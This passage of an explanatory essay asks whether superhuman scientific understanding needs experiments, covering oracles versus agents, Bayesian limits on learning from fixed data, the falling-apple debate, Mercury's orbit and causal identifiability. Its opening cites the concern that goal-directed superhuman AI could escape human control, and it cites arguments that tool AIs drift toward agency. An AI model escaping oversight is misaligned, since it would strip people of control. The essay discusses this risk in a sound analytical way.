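# Whether superhuman scientific understanding requires experiments and action in the world

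## What exactly is in dispute?

Scientists learn by observing, as astronomers do with planets, and by experimenting, as chemists do in a flask. Philosophers and statisticians have long argued over how much can be learned from observation alone. Artificial intelligence has given the argument a new form, because large AI systems acquire much of their ability from text, images and measurements that people collected before training. Some writers expect a sufficiently intelligent system to work out most of science from such data, while others hold that discovery needs a learner that chooses its own data, intervenes in the world and observes the result.

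The answer matters for how people build AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose an AI that explains the world but pursues no goals in it, because they think superhuman AI with goals could escape human control. Such a system would lose little if understanding can grow without action. Otherwise, making AI safer this way would limit what it can understand, and the extent of the limit depends on which of several claims about experiments is true.

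### The terms

An *oracle* is a system that answers questions but does not itself act in the world, such as a program that reads a chest scan and reports the probability of a tumour. An *agent* chooses actions to bring about outcomes. For example, an automatic insulin pump measures blood sugar and adjusts the dose to keep the level in range.

*Observational data* are records of what happened when nobody set the variables on purpose, such as a hospital's files on which patients took aspirin and which later had heart attacks. An *intervention* sets a variable so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Statisticians write this as do(X = x). A ward that gave aspirin to every patient who arrived in March, whatever their condition, would be carrying out do(aspirin = yes). An *experiment* is an intervention made to learn from the result, such as a trial in which a coin toss decides whether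 each patient gets aspirin or a placebo.

The words "on purpose" could also describe the hospital files, since a doctor decided on every aspirin in them. But the doctor based that decision on the patient's age, history and complaints, which also affect the risk of a heart attack. The trial differs only in that a coin toss decides who takes aspirin, so those factors no longer influence the choice.

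Agency comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues break it into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. A person with locked-in syndrome, conscious but unable to move, can be very intelligent and have no affordances. A chess program selects moves that help it win, whereas a program that only learns to match its probabilities to the data doesn't favour any outcome. An oracle can also affect the world through the people who use it. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of a route planner, which only displays a list of roads but changes the traffic because many drivers follow its directions. The definition of an oracle excludes only systems that take the action themselves.

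### What would count as superhuman understanding

The simplest measure of understanding is prediction. If a system could forecast better than any doctor which patients will return to hospital within a month, many people would call that understanding.

In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) imagine an oracle that always correctly predicts how a particle collision, a chemical reaction or a protein will behave. They hold that scientists would still want to understand how it reached its answers. They draw on a criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, under which scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, meaning one whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculation. Krenn's own research shows that people can have a correct answer without this kind of understanding. His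 group's programs have designed physics experiments that no human physicist could find, and people then usually needed weeks to work out why a design succeeded.

A thinner notion of understanding suits machines better. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that a system understands a property of a target when it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the target and supports reliable prediction. This too comes in degrees, from none in a system that has memorised its examples to a lot in one with a compact model that works across many conditions. Freeborn argues that neural networks often reach this kind of understanding, but in fragments that seldom join into a few general principles.

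Understanding can also be measured by correct answers about interventions. This test goes beyond forecasting and does not depend on whether anyone finds the theory intelligible. Stained fingers predict lung cancer quite well because smoking causes both, but scrubbing the fingers does not prevent the cancer. A system could be the world's best at forecasting lung cancer from stained fingers and still be wrong about the effect of scrubbing them. The dispute over experiments matters most here, since doctors mostly want to know what will happen if they intervene.

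On any of these measures, "better than any human" is a much lower bar than "complete". No cardiologist has read all of cardiology. A system that had, and that combined the findings competently, might outdo every living cardiologist even if hundreds of questions remained open because nobody had run the trials needed to answer them. Arguments that data have limits usually show that a system's understanding would be incomplete, but they do not show that the limit is anywhere near the human level. Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from treating these as the same claim.

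### Four claims that people run together

People who say that "AI will need experiments" may mean any of the following.

- (a) *The given data leave the truth undetermined.* More than one account of the world fits them, and a cleverer reader cannot change that.
- (b) *Choosing data is more efficient.* A learner that picks its next question or example (active learning) gets to the answer with less data than one that takes whatever comes (passive learning).
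- (c) *The learner must act itself.* The same results, from somebody else's hands, would not do.
- (d) *Goal-directed systems learn better.* A system that pursues outcomes ends up understanding more than one that only models its data.

Claim (a) could mean that there is too little data or that the data are of the wrong kind. Ten patients may be too few to show whether a drug works, and more patients of the same sort will help. But if doctors give the drug mainly to the sickest patients, a million records may leave the question as unsettled as ten thousand did. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* when unlimited data of the available kind, plus stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. A quantity that is not identifiable requires another kind of data or an extra assumption.

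Each of the four claims can be true while the other three are false. Suppose people who take a certain vitamin live longer. The vitamin may help them, or careful people may both take vitamins and live longer, and the existing records fit both explanations. If only one trial is feasible and it would settle the question, the existing data still leave the truth undetermined, but choosing the experiment takes no skill, any clinic can run the trial and post the results, and a reader with no goals can draw the conclusion.

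The claim about efficiency can also be true on its own. Suppose a trial of 2,000 patients is certain to answer some question. Gwern, drawing on the statistics of sequential trials, points out that a trial that checks its results after each batch and stops once they are clear can often finish with a fraction of the patients. Choosing when to stop saves time and money, but the full trial would have reached the same answer, nurses can give all the treatments, and the stopping rule is a formula.

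The claim that a learner must act for itself is about the learner's make-up. A student surgeon might be unable to learn how tightly to pull a stitch without pulling stitches herself, even if she had films and force measurements from ten thousand operations that contained everything there is to know about it. Her instructor could choose the exercises, and goals beyond the drill would not help her, but she would still have to do the stitching. Whether any machine learner resembles her is an empirical question, and the vitamin example does not help answer it.

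Suppose two programs read the same sufficient archive of medical cases in the same order, and neither collects new facts or interacts with patients. One has the goal of raising its share of correct diagnoses, and spends extra computing time on the cases where that helps. It might well become the more accurate of the two. Gwern would count its decisions about computing time as actions. His list of useful actions includes choosing which parts of an input to process, choosing training examples, designing the network and exploring an outside environment, most of which happen inside the machine. So a system may be rather agent-like in how it learns even if its only outward behavior is answering questions.

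One common mistake is to conclude that the AI must intervene because somebody must, which requires claim (c) as well as claim (a). Another is to conclude that learning is impossible without choice because choice makes it faster. Choice does become necessary when the passive route would take more patients than exist, but that depends on the numbers in each case.

### A ladder of five steps

It helps to sort learners by where their data come from.

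1. *Observations only.* The learner has records of a world in which nobody intervened, like the aspirin files.
2. *Records that include other people's experiments.* Trial reports and laboratory results join the files, but the learner had no say in which experiments people ran.
3. *Experiments that the learner requests and others run.* The system names the trial it would find most informative, a hospital carries it out, and the results come back.
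4. *Experiments that the learner chooses and runs.* A robotic laboratory picks the next compound from a list that people drew up, tests it, and picks again.
5. *A goal-directed agent that acts freely.* Experiments are now one means among many. The system can rent laboratories, hire staff and build instruments in the service of whatever it is trying to bring about.

Each step adds one main thing. Step two adds interventions, step three lets the learner choose its data, step four lets it carry out the interventions itself, and step five gives it broad goals and the freedom to pursue them. The four claims match these additions fairly well, although the two diagnosis programs show that claim (d) can also apply at lower steps. A comparison that skips steps is therefore hard to interpret. If an agent on step five discovers more than a system on step two, the cause may be its choice of data, the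 fact that it carries out its own interventions, or its goals, and the result alone doesn't show which.

Although an oracle trained on the scientific literature only reads, it is on step two because the literature is full of interventions: people mixed the chemicals, knocked out the genes and gave half the patients a placebo. If such an oracle comes up with something new, that is evidence about how much was left to learn from past experiments, but only weak evidence about what watching alone could achieve.

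Thought experiments also move between the steps. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) illustrates step two when humans in a simulated universe read a handful of physics papers by their slow-witted alien simulators and learn far more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had. The story's better-known claim, that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would soon be considering general relativity, belongs to step one and is much bolder.

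Steps two and three can be just as hard to separate in practice. One of Gwern's examples is a program that learns from chemical structures, each labeled by whether it proved a useful drug in humans, and then sorts new structures for doctors to test. This is step two, because the labels come from past trials. If the new results are fed back into the program and it starts picking compounds for what it would learn from them, it has moved to step three without gaining any power to act.

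### Who holds what

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, accept that even very fast minds must sometimes wait for experimental results. But in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that better thinking can replace many tests and that existing data are sometimes enough (*Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*). They add that AIs tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective (*Aren’t AIs just tools?*). The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in his essay *Thinkism* that no intelligence could discover how the human body works by reading and contemplating all the existing literature. Gwern thinks agents will beat oracles at learning and inference as well as at getting things done. The computer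 scientist Boaz Barak grants that agents are useful but thinks most of a system's intelligence comes from training it to predict static data. Yoshua Bengio, lead author of the 2025 paper, believes a system without goals can propose experiments for people to run.

These writers disagree about the four claims less often than their tone suggests. Kelly and Bengio can both be right, since Bengio's scheme includes the experiments that Kelly insists on. Kelly instead disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, over how much of science falls under claim (a). Gwern disagrees with Barak and Bengio over claim (d). Almost no one in this group defends claim (c). Kelly comes nearest when he writes that useful AIs "have to be embodied in the world", but his examples, a particle collider and the slow metabolism of a cell, show only that somebody has to run the experiment and wait.

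## How much could a perfect reasoner get out of a fixed body of data?

The easiest way to judge whether a body of data can settle a question is to consider a reasoner that makes no mistakes and has unlimited time. If that reasoner could not choose between two accounts of the world, no AI could either. If people have not settled a question that it could, they have failed to use data that were good enough. Probability theory describes this ideal reasoner exactly, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out its limits.

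### How evidence moves belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a reasoner's beliefs. It is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds measure how strongly the reasoner favours one hypothesis over another before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds measure this afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose a doctor puts the odds of infection at 1 to 9, and a positive test is 18 times as probable in infected patients as in healthy ones. After a positive test, the odds are 18 to 9, or 2 to 1.

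Evidence that doubles the odds on a hypothesis carries one *bit*. If a reasoner considers N hypotheses equally likely, the odds on the true one start at 1 to N − 1. After k bits in its favour they are 2^k to N − 1, so it becomes more likely than all the others together once k passes roughly log₂ N. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky gives the example of 100 million hypotheses, which take about 27 bits. A test that a false hypothesis has a one-in-a-million chance of passing carries only about 20 bits, and around a hundred false hypotheses would pass it.

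Each binary digit of data can supply at most one of those bits on average. Suppose the hypotheses that predict a 1 as the next digit hold a share p of the probability, and those that predict a 0 hold the rest. On average, the digit removes 2p(1 − p) of the probability, which is never more than half. But this limit is generous. Four letters of text take up more than 27 digits, and a webcam frame can take up millions. If the number of digits were all that mattered, almost any photograph could single out a theory of physics.

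A stricter limit applies when two hypotheses give the data the same probability. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds, however much data of the same sort is added. Rival causal explanations are often in this position, even with unlimited records. Further thought can still change the odds an ordinary reasoner assigns, since they may have overlooked some consequence of a hypothesis and so have the wrong likelihoods, but it cannot change the odds for an ideal reasoner, who has overlooked nothing.

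Bayes' rule does not supply the prior odds. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to set them. He treated each hypothesis as a computer program that prints out the data, and gave a program of length L bits the weight 2^−L. A program ten bits longer than another therefore starts out 1/1,024 as likely. The reasoner discards every program whose output disagrees with what it has seen, and predicts from the rest in proportion to their weights. This procedure, called *Solomonoff induction*, formalizes the old advice to prefer simple explanations.

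When two programs fit the data equally well, the reasoner favors the shorter one by the same factor until new data separate them. This preference comes entirely from the prior, and it is wrong if the longer program is the true one. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, and changing the language can shift them by up to the length of a translator between the two languages. This shift hardly matters once the data strongly favor one program over the other, but it can decide which ranks higher when the data don't.

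### The falling apple

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction as the standard for how much anyone could learn from a given set of observations. In the story, the aliens' first message is a picture of 4,194,304 bits, and the best minds on Earth study it for ten years. They have no way to experiment on its source, so they test theories on data they hold back, showing brilliant students only the first 32 rows and scoring the students' models on the other 224.

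Even in the story, the physicists can infer only so much from the data they have. After ten years, two theories of the first picture remain, and the first 128 bits of the second picture discredit one of them. A third picture then forces a major change in the laws of motion they had inferred from the first two.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that a Bayesian superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple would, by the third frame, have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps not the dominant one. He does not say that three frames would confirm the theory. The superintelligence might even guess it from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass. *Changing the Definition of Science* describes how it would reach the theory. It notices that the distance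 fallen grows as the square of the time, invents calculus and generalises to Newton's laws. It dislikes that Newton's gravity acts instantly at a distance, looks for a theory with a speed limit, and arrives at general relativity as a hypothesis that might be worth testing.

Solomonoff's reasoner, taken literally, starts with every theory that a computer can simulate, so it is already considering general relativity before anyone switches on the camera. Seeing the apple could only change how much weight it gives the theory.

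The most thorough reply is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It argues against a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's, that the superintelligence would give Newtonian gravity a high probability after three frames, and relativity a "decently high likelihood" after one frame of an apple and one of grass. titotal addresses this stronger claim on the grounds that merely writing down an equation means little, since a monkey at a typewriter could do it.

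titotal grants that a few frames would teach a superintelligence a lot. From two images of a slightly rotated apple it could work out that objects exist in three dimensions, and a third would show that motion can speed up. But returns diminish quickly, because frame 2,001 of a fall contains almost nothing that the first 2,000 did not. More pixels don't help either if they show the wrong thing, as with a 400-megapixel photograph taken in the dark with the lens cap on.

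The fall is also weak evidence about why things fall. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force, or objects might respond to some unseen property like electric charge. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture, about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it, whose centre is millions of times farther away than anything in view. The picture doesn't show how the force changes with distance, so an inverse-cube law would fit as well as an inverse-square law.

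Two apples falling side by side look, if anything, like evidence against Newton's theory of gravity, because they do not visibly attract each other. For apples of 100 grams half a metre apart, the attraction is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on each apple with billions of times that force. With no other forces acting, each apple would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of that, apparently because the calculation omits the division by the apple's mass.) To measure the attraction between two balls in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish had to design an experiment with a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate torsion balance and a box to keep out the wind.

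The blade of grass has similar problems, since its bend depends on its stiffness, density and mass, which the picture doesn't show. titotal then reveals that both images in the post came from computer graphics. No law of gravity, Newton's or Einstein's, was used to make them, so a reasoner that deduced relativity from them would have been right about our universe by luck.

Several people who commented on the post thought titotal had underrated the ideal reasoner. One objection is that the inverse-square law is no evidence for Newton over Einstein. Newton's theory predicts it exactly and relativity predicts it very nearly, so on this evidence the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and everything depends on the prior. Einstein's field equations are short:

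R_μν − ½ R g_μν + Λ g_μν = κ T_μν

The terms on the left describe the curvature of space and time, and T stands for the matter and energy that curve it. People find Newton's formula simpler partly because they take flat space for granted and have to learn the geometry of curved space. Relativity is also much harder to calculate with, but Solomonoff's prior penalises only a program's length, not its running time. One commenter guessed that relativity would fit in under a kilobyte, while a pair of images might hold several megabytes.

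titotal answered that a reasoner with only three pictures has no need of either theory. The rule that things accelerate downward at a constant rate is shorter than both and fits equally well. Relativity looked natural to Einstein because he already had the laws of electromagnetism and evidence that the speed of light is constant.

Another commenter raised a problem for both sides. Besides the laws of physics, a program that prints webcam frames must describe a planet, an apple, a camera and the rules that turn all of this into pixels. If these additions make up most of the program's length, the ideal reasoner may well prefer a world with stranger laws that produce the pixels more directly.

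The best counter-reply relies on evidence in the image other than the fall. A real photograph also records shadows, highlights, colours and the bending of light in drops of water, so a reasoner might get from optics to the laws of electromagnetism and from there to relativity. This path avoids the weakness of gravity, but the camera records only three numbers per pixel, the brightness through a red, a green and a blue filter, and the reasoner doesn't know what light the filters let through. Even with this limitation, the frames may well make relativity somewhat more probable, though nobody in the exchange worked out by how much.

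### What the fall contains

For the fall alone the amount is easy to estimate. General relativity changes Newton's prediction for an object dropped from height h by a fraction of order gh/c², where g is the acceleration of gravity and c the speed of light. For a fall of one metre:

gh/c² ≈ (9.8 × 1) / (3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 10⁻¹⁶

Over a metre, this comes to about 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than a tenth of the width of a proton. A webcam that spreads a one-metre view over a thousand pixels resolves about a millimetre. Even if fitting the apple's outline improved this a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁵ metres, the relativistic shift would still be a hundred billion times smaller than the measurement error. If the errors are random and independent, each frame provides around 10⁻²² bits about which theory is right. A reasoner would need about 10²² frames to collect one bit, which would take roughly a thousand times the age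 of the universe at 30 frames per second.

This estimate is generous, because it assumes that the reasoner already knows the local strength of gravity and the drag of the air to the same precision. Dimopoulos, Graham and colleagues (2008), in *Testing General Relativity with Atom Interferometry*, calculated the corrections for atoms in free fall in a laboratory. The largest is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of ordinary gravity, but it is almost the same everywhere in the room, so it can be distinguished from slightly stronger gravity only by its variation with height. Over ten metres, that variation is roughly 10⁻¹⁵ of gravity, about a million times smaller than the correction itself. The corrections that depend on the atoms' speed are about as small.

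To detect relativistic effects, physicists proposed launching a cloud of chilled rubidium atoms up a ten-metre vacuum tube and using laser pulses to split and recombine the atoms' paths. They would then vary the launch speed, the timing and the lasers. The relativistic effects change with these settings differently from the background effects, so the experimenters can separate the two. The physicists point out that astronomers often cannot do this, because astronomers have little control over what they observe.

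Relativity also makes a higher clock run faster, and the fractional difference in rate over a height h is again gh/c². Physicists have measured this difference between two clocks 30 centimetres apart in height, and even across a millimetre-sized cloud of atoms, according to *A lab-based test of the gravitational redshift with a miniature clock network* (2022). So any ordinary room contains evidence for relativity, but a webcam does not record it.

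### Mercury, Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers did have records that could tell the two theories apart. Mercury's path around the Sun is an ellipse, and its closest point to the Sun, the *perihelion*, moves slowly forward. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier re-examined timed observations of Mercury crossing the Sun's disc between 1697 and 1848. In 1859 he reported that the perihelion was moving 38 arcseconds (1/3600 of a degree each) per century faster than Newton's theory predicted. Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 43 in 1882, according to *The Weak Field Approximation of General Relativity* (2022). titotal's post uses the older number.

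*The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) shows how small the unexplained part of the advance was. About 5,026 arcseconds per century come from the slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis, which shifts the astronomers' frame of reference, and another 532 come from the pull of the other planets. Astronomers had to subtract both before they could see the discrepancy.

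General relativity accounts for Mercury's extra perihelion advance with a formula that has no adjustable parameters. *A new general relativistic contribution to Mercury's perihelion advance* (Will 2018) gives the extra advance per orbit as 6πGm/(c²p), where G is Newton's constant, m is the mass of the Sun and p is a length set by the orbit's size and shape. For Mercury this is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians, roughly five billion times the fraction for the falling apple. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, over which the advance adds up to 42.98 arcseconds.

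In 1915, Einstein published his calculation that general relativity adds 43 arcseconds per century to the precession of Mercury's orbit. The astronomers' figure at the time was 45 ± 5, according to *Tests of General Relativity* (2017). If the 5 is a standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve, Newton's theory misses by nine standard deviations, and the likelihood ratio favours Einstein's by about 58 bits. The bell curve is unreliable that far from its centre, but far fewer than 58 bits would have been enough to decide between the two theories.

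That calculation compares Einstein's theory with Newton's theory plus the known planets. A Newtonian could always add another planet, and had good reason to try because this had worked for Uranus. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course, and in 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position on his first night of searching. When Mercury also strayed from its calculated path, Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers named it Vulcan and looked for it for decades, but found no evidence that it existed.

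An extra mass or a different law of gravity could have explained the anomalies in the orbits of both Uranus and Mercury, and the discovery of Neptune made an extra mass seem more likely for Mercury too. Telescopes settled both cases. Galle found Neptune, but later searches found no mass that could explain Mercury's orbit. This took new observations but no intervention, since astronomers only had to choose where to point their telescopes.

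A perfect reasoner might have managed with fewer searches. The program would need Vulcan's mass and orbit as extra numbers, chosen to fit. Relativity gives the right advance from constants that physicists had already measured, and *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment* (Will, 2014) notes that it does so without spoiling the agreement with the other planets. It is hard to calculate whether avoiding the extra numbers would have outweighed the length of Einstein's equations, but Newcomb's records quite plausibly already favoured relativity in 1882, a generation before anyone had thought of it. This supports Yudkowsky's general point much better than the apple does.

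### Inventing a theory and having grounds to believe it

*Einstein's Speed*, by Yudkowsky, describes how Einstein reached relativity from general principles rather than by looking for a curve that fitted Mercury's orbit. Einstein began with the idea that nobody in a closed room should be able to tell how fast the room is moving, extended it to acceleration, and used the fact that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on. In Yudkowsky's account, he learned the general character of physical law from the laws physicists already had, which let him predict the next one. Much of that knowledge came from other people's experiments, with magnets and currents for example, so Einstein was well above pure observation on the ladder of five steps.

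Yudkowsky adds that, as far as he knows, Einstein used Mercury only at the end, to check his answer. But Will writes that Einstein used Mercury to filter his preliminary theories, and finally rejected the draft theory he had developed with Marcel Grossmann because it gave the wrong value for the advance of Mercury's perihelion. In November 1915 the new equations gave the right value. The old observations thus helped Einstein select the theory as well as confirm it.

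In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky argues that finding the right theory takes evidence. If general relativity is one of hundreds of millions of possible theories, Einstein needed nearly 30 bits of evidence to pick it out. It would be a strange coincidence if he had only just enough, so he probably had good grounds for confidence before anyone tested a new prediction. A comment on the essay objects that most theorists are sure of their theories and most are wrong, so Einstein may just be the lucky one people remember. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky accepts that people mostly remember the theorists who were right, but he thinks there are too many possible theories, and Einstein was right too often, for luck to explain all of his success.

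The same disagreement lies behind a long dispute over whether old data can confirm a new theory. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out a problem for Bayesians. Astronomers in 1915 were already certain of Mercury's anomaly, so Bayes' rule seems to imply that it could not raise their confidence in relativity. An ideal reasoner never faces this problem, because it starts with every theory before the data arrive, and the product of the likelihood ratios is the same whatever order the data come in. People, however, invent theories after seeing some of the data, and can adjust them until they fit.

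Suppose a rival kind of theory could have given any advance of Mercury's perihelion between 0 and 100 arcseconds per century with equal probability. A prediction of 43 and a measurement of 45 ± 5 would then favour Einstein's theory over the rival by only about seven to one, or just under three bits. A theorist who tried eight drafts of a theory and kept whichever matched would have cancelled that advantage. An outsider who doesn't know how many drafts there were, or how much freedom each one allowed, has good reason to ask for a new prediction.

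Relativity's new prediction was that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds at its edge, twice the Newtonian value. American Scientist's *Judging Einstein* explains that this doubling made the eclipse of May 1919 a sharper test. The British astronomer Arthur Eddington and his colleagues photographed the stars around the darkened Sun from Brazil and the island of Príncipe, and announced that Einstein was right. Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* reports that many physicists and historians have since doubted that the measurements were accurate enough to decide the matter, and that some philosophers have accused Eddington of bias. Yudkowsky himself thinks the result favoured relativity "essentially by luck".

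Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that careful thinkers already knew from Mercury's orbit that Einstein was right. They think the rule that only new observations count is there to compensate for scientists' tendency towards hindsight and cheating. They are right that an ideal reasoner has no use for the rule. But an AI that invents its theories after reading the data is in the position Einstein was in with Mercury, and unless someone can check how many theories it tried, people would be sensible to test its predictions too. New instruments later gave relativity much stronger support. Radio signals that passed close to the Sun on their way to and from the Cassini spacecraft matched its prediction to within a few parts in 100,000, according to the figures Will cites.

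No machine can be the ideal reasoner, because Solomonoff induction is uncomputable. It would have to run every possible program, including those that never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which ones those are. Setting a time limit makes the method computable but excludes any hypothesis that takes too long to run. These computational limits don't change what the data can support. As Yudkowsky says in *Science Isn't Strict Enough*, a Bayesian answer exists even when it is too hard to calculate. A real system can therefore fail because the data don't separate the candidates or because it never thinks of the right one. Greater intelligence can help a great deal with the second problem, but not with the first. Le Verrier published Mercury's anomaly in 1859, and nobody came up with the theory that explained it, general relativity, until 1915.

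## What can observation not settle, however much of it there is?

Old records of Mercury could favour Einstein over Newton because the two theories predict slightly different orbits. But rival answers to a causal question often predict exactly the same records. The likelihood ratio between them is then 1, so more records of the same kind can't favour either answer. This can happen with only two yes-or-no variables.

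### Three models of one table

Suppose a survey asks a great many people whether they exercise (X = 1 if they do) and whether they sleep well (Y = 1 if they do). The answers could come about in at least three ways.

- *Model A: exercise improves sleep.* X is a fair coin. Y copies X with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise.
- *Model B: good sleep leads people to exercise.* Y is a fair coin, and X copies Y with probability 0.9.
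- *Model C: neither affects the other.* A hidden fair coin decides whether a person's job has regular hours. People with regular hours always exercise and the others never do, while Y copies the hidden coin with probability 0.9.

All three models predict the same survey results: 45% of people exercise and sleep well, 45% do neither, 5% exercise but sleep badly, and 5% sleep well without exercising. But they make different predictions about what would happen if somebody intervened, for instance by making everyone exercise or by giving everyone a perfect sleeping pill.

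| Model | Chance of sleeping well under do(X = 1) | Chance of exercising under do(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under model B, compulsory exercise does not change sleep, because sleep does not depend on exercise. Under model C, compulsory exercise breaks the link between working hours and exercise but changes nobody's hours, so half the people still sleep well. Intervening on exercise therefore distinguishes A from B and C, and intervening on sleep distinguishes B from C.

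No survey of X and Y could distinguish A from B, even with a billion respondents. Preferring simpler hypotheses doesn't help either, since swapping the names of X and Y turns each hypothesis into the other.

The survey narrows the answer a little. If everyone exercised, nothing would change for the 45% who already exercise and sleep well, or for the 5% who exercise and sleep badly. The other half don't exercise, and the survey can't show how they would sleep if they did. So between 45% and 95% of people would sleep well if everyone exercised. By the same reasoning, between 5% and 55% would sleep well if nobody did. Exercise could therefore raise the share of good sleepers by as much as 90 percentage points or lower it by as much as 10, and surveying more people would not narrow that range.

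### What a causal graph leaves in the data

With more variables, observation can sometimes reveal the direction of an arrow. Three variables S, T and W can form three basic patterns. In a *chain*, S → T → W, rain wets the road and the wet road makes cars skid. In a *fork*, S ← T → W, smoking stains the fingers and also causes cancer. In a *collider*, S → T ← W, a flat battery or an empty tank stops a car from starting.

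The chain and the fork look the same in the data. In both, S and W are associated overall, but not among cases with the same T. A driver who knows the road is wet learns nothing more about the risk of skidding from hearing that it rained. A collider shows the opposite pattern. Flat batteries and empty tanks are unrelated among cars in general, but among cars that won't start, those with a full tank are much more likely to have a flat battery. An observer can therefore recognise a collider, but cannot tell a chain from a fork, or a chain from the same chain reversed.

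Graphs that imply the same pattern of independences are *Markov equivalent*. Gregorini, Boldrini and Valerio (2025) explain in *DODO* that programs that learn graphs from observation alone typically return a class of equivalent graphs rather than a single graph. Two graphs are equivalent when they directly connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not directly connected.

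Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, note that three variables allow 25 causal graphs without loops. These fall into 11 classes, and the graphs in each class imply the same independences. Only four graphs have a class to themselves: the three colliders and the graph with no arrows. The worst case is a graph in which an arrow connects every pair of variables. It implies no independences, so observation reveals none of the directions. Ten variables connected this way have 3,628,800 possible causal orders, and observation cannot distinguish them.

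These counts assume that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones. Without that assumption, model C and similar models must also be considered, and the classes grow much larger.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels. *Seeing* covers what one observation implies about another, such as whether people who took aspirin are less likely to have a headache an hour later. *Doing* covers interventions, such as whether my headache will go if I take an aspirin. *Imagining* covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether my headache, which went after I took an aspirin, would have gone anyway. Experiments can answer questions about doing but generally not about imagining, because nobody can both take and not take the same pill.

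*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented medical example in which observed survival rates are misleading about a drug's effect. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps these patients and harms everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom happen to be resistant. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. But 25% of all patients would survive if everyone took the drug, against 40% if no one did.

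At the level of imagining, we also learn that the drug would have saved only about 2% of the untreated patients who died and would have killed about 90% of the untreated patients who lived. So the doctors chose well whom to treat, but treating everyone would be a disaster.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps almost always exist. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* covers systems with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. For almost every such system, there is another that matches it on every question at one level but differs on some question at the next level up. "Almost every" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

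Observation alone never determines how a system responds to interventions. If any variable in the system affects another, one can build a copy in which a single hidden variable drives all of them and none of them affects another. The copy produces identical records but responds differently to interventions, as model C does compared with model A.

For any system in which no variable affects another, one can construct a second system that would produce the same records but does contain an effect. Suppose each patient has an independent 50% chance of having each of two hidden traits. Patients with the first trait always survive, and a drug saves those who have only the second. Doctors prescribe the drug only to patients who have both traits or neither. The records then show 50% survival with and without the drug, yet giving it to everyone would raise survival to 75%, because it would save the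 quarter of patients who have only the second trait and never receive it.

Bareinboim and colleagues point out that no amount of computing time, memory or data lets us infer anything at a higher level from information confined to a lower one.

The theorem covers only inference without extra assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result for causal inference. Much of their field consists of finding assumptions that make such inference possible. The theorem also guarantees only that some question at the higher level stays open, and bounds like those on exercise and sleep can still narrow the answer.

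All rival systems count equally in the theorem. A world in which one hidden variable produces every correlation in medicine counts against identifiability as much as an ordinary one does, although few doctors would take it seriously. The theorem also concerns the kind of knowledge a reasoner needs, not who gathers it. Its corollary is that answering a question at one level requires knowledge from that level or above. A printed report of a clinical trial therefore provides knowledge about the effects of actions, even to a reader who took no part in the trial.

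### Assumptions that close the gap

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, write that conclusions about interventions need assumptions beyond those needed for associations. Several kinds of assumption are enough, but each only under its own conditions.

*Time order* is the easiest to establish. Causes come before their effects, so if everyone in the survey exercised in the morning and the sleep question concerned the following night, that night's sleep cannot have caused the exercise. This rules out the simple form of model B, but not model C, because regular working hours come before both. Earlier sleep may also have affected the exercise. Someone who slept badly that night had probably slept badly for years, which may have kept her from exercising that morning. Past sleep would then be a common cause of both the exercise and that night's sleep.

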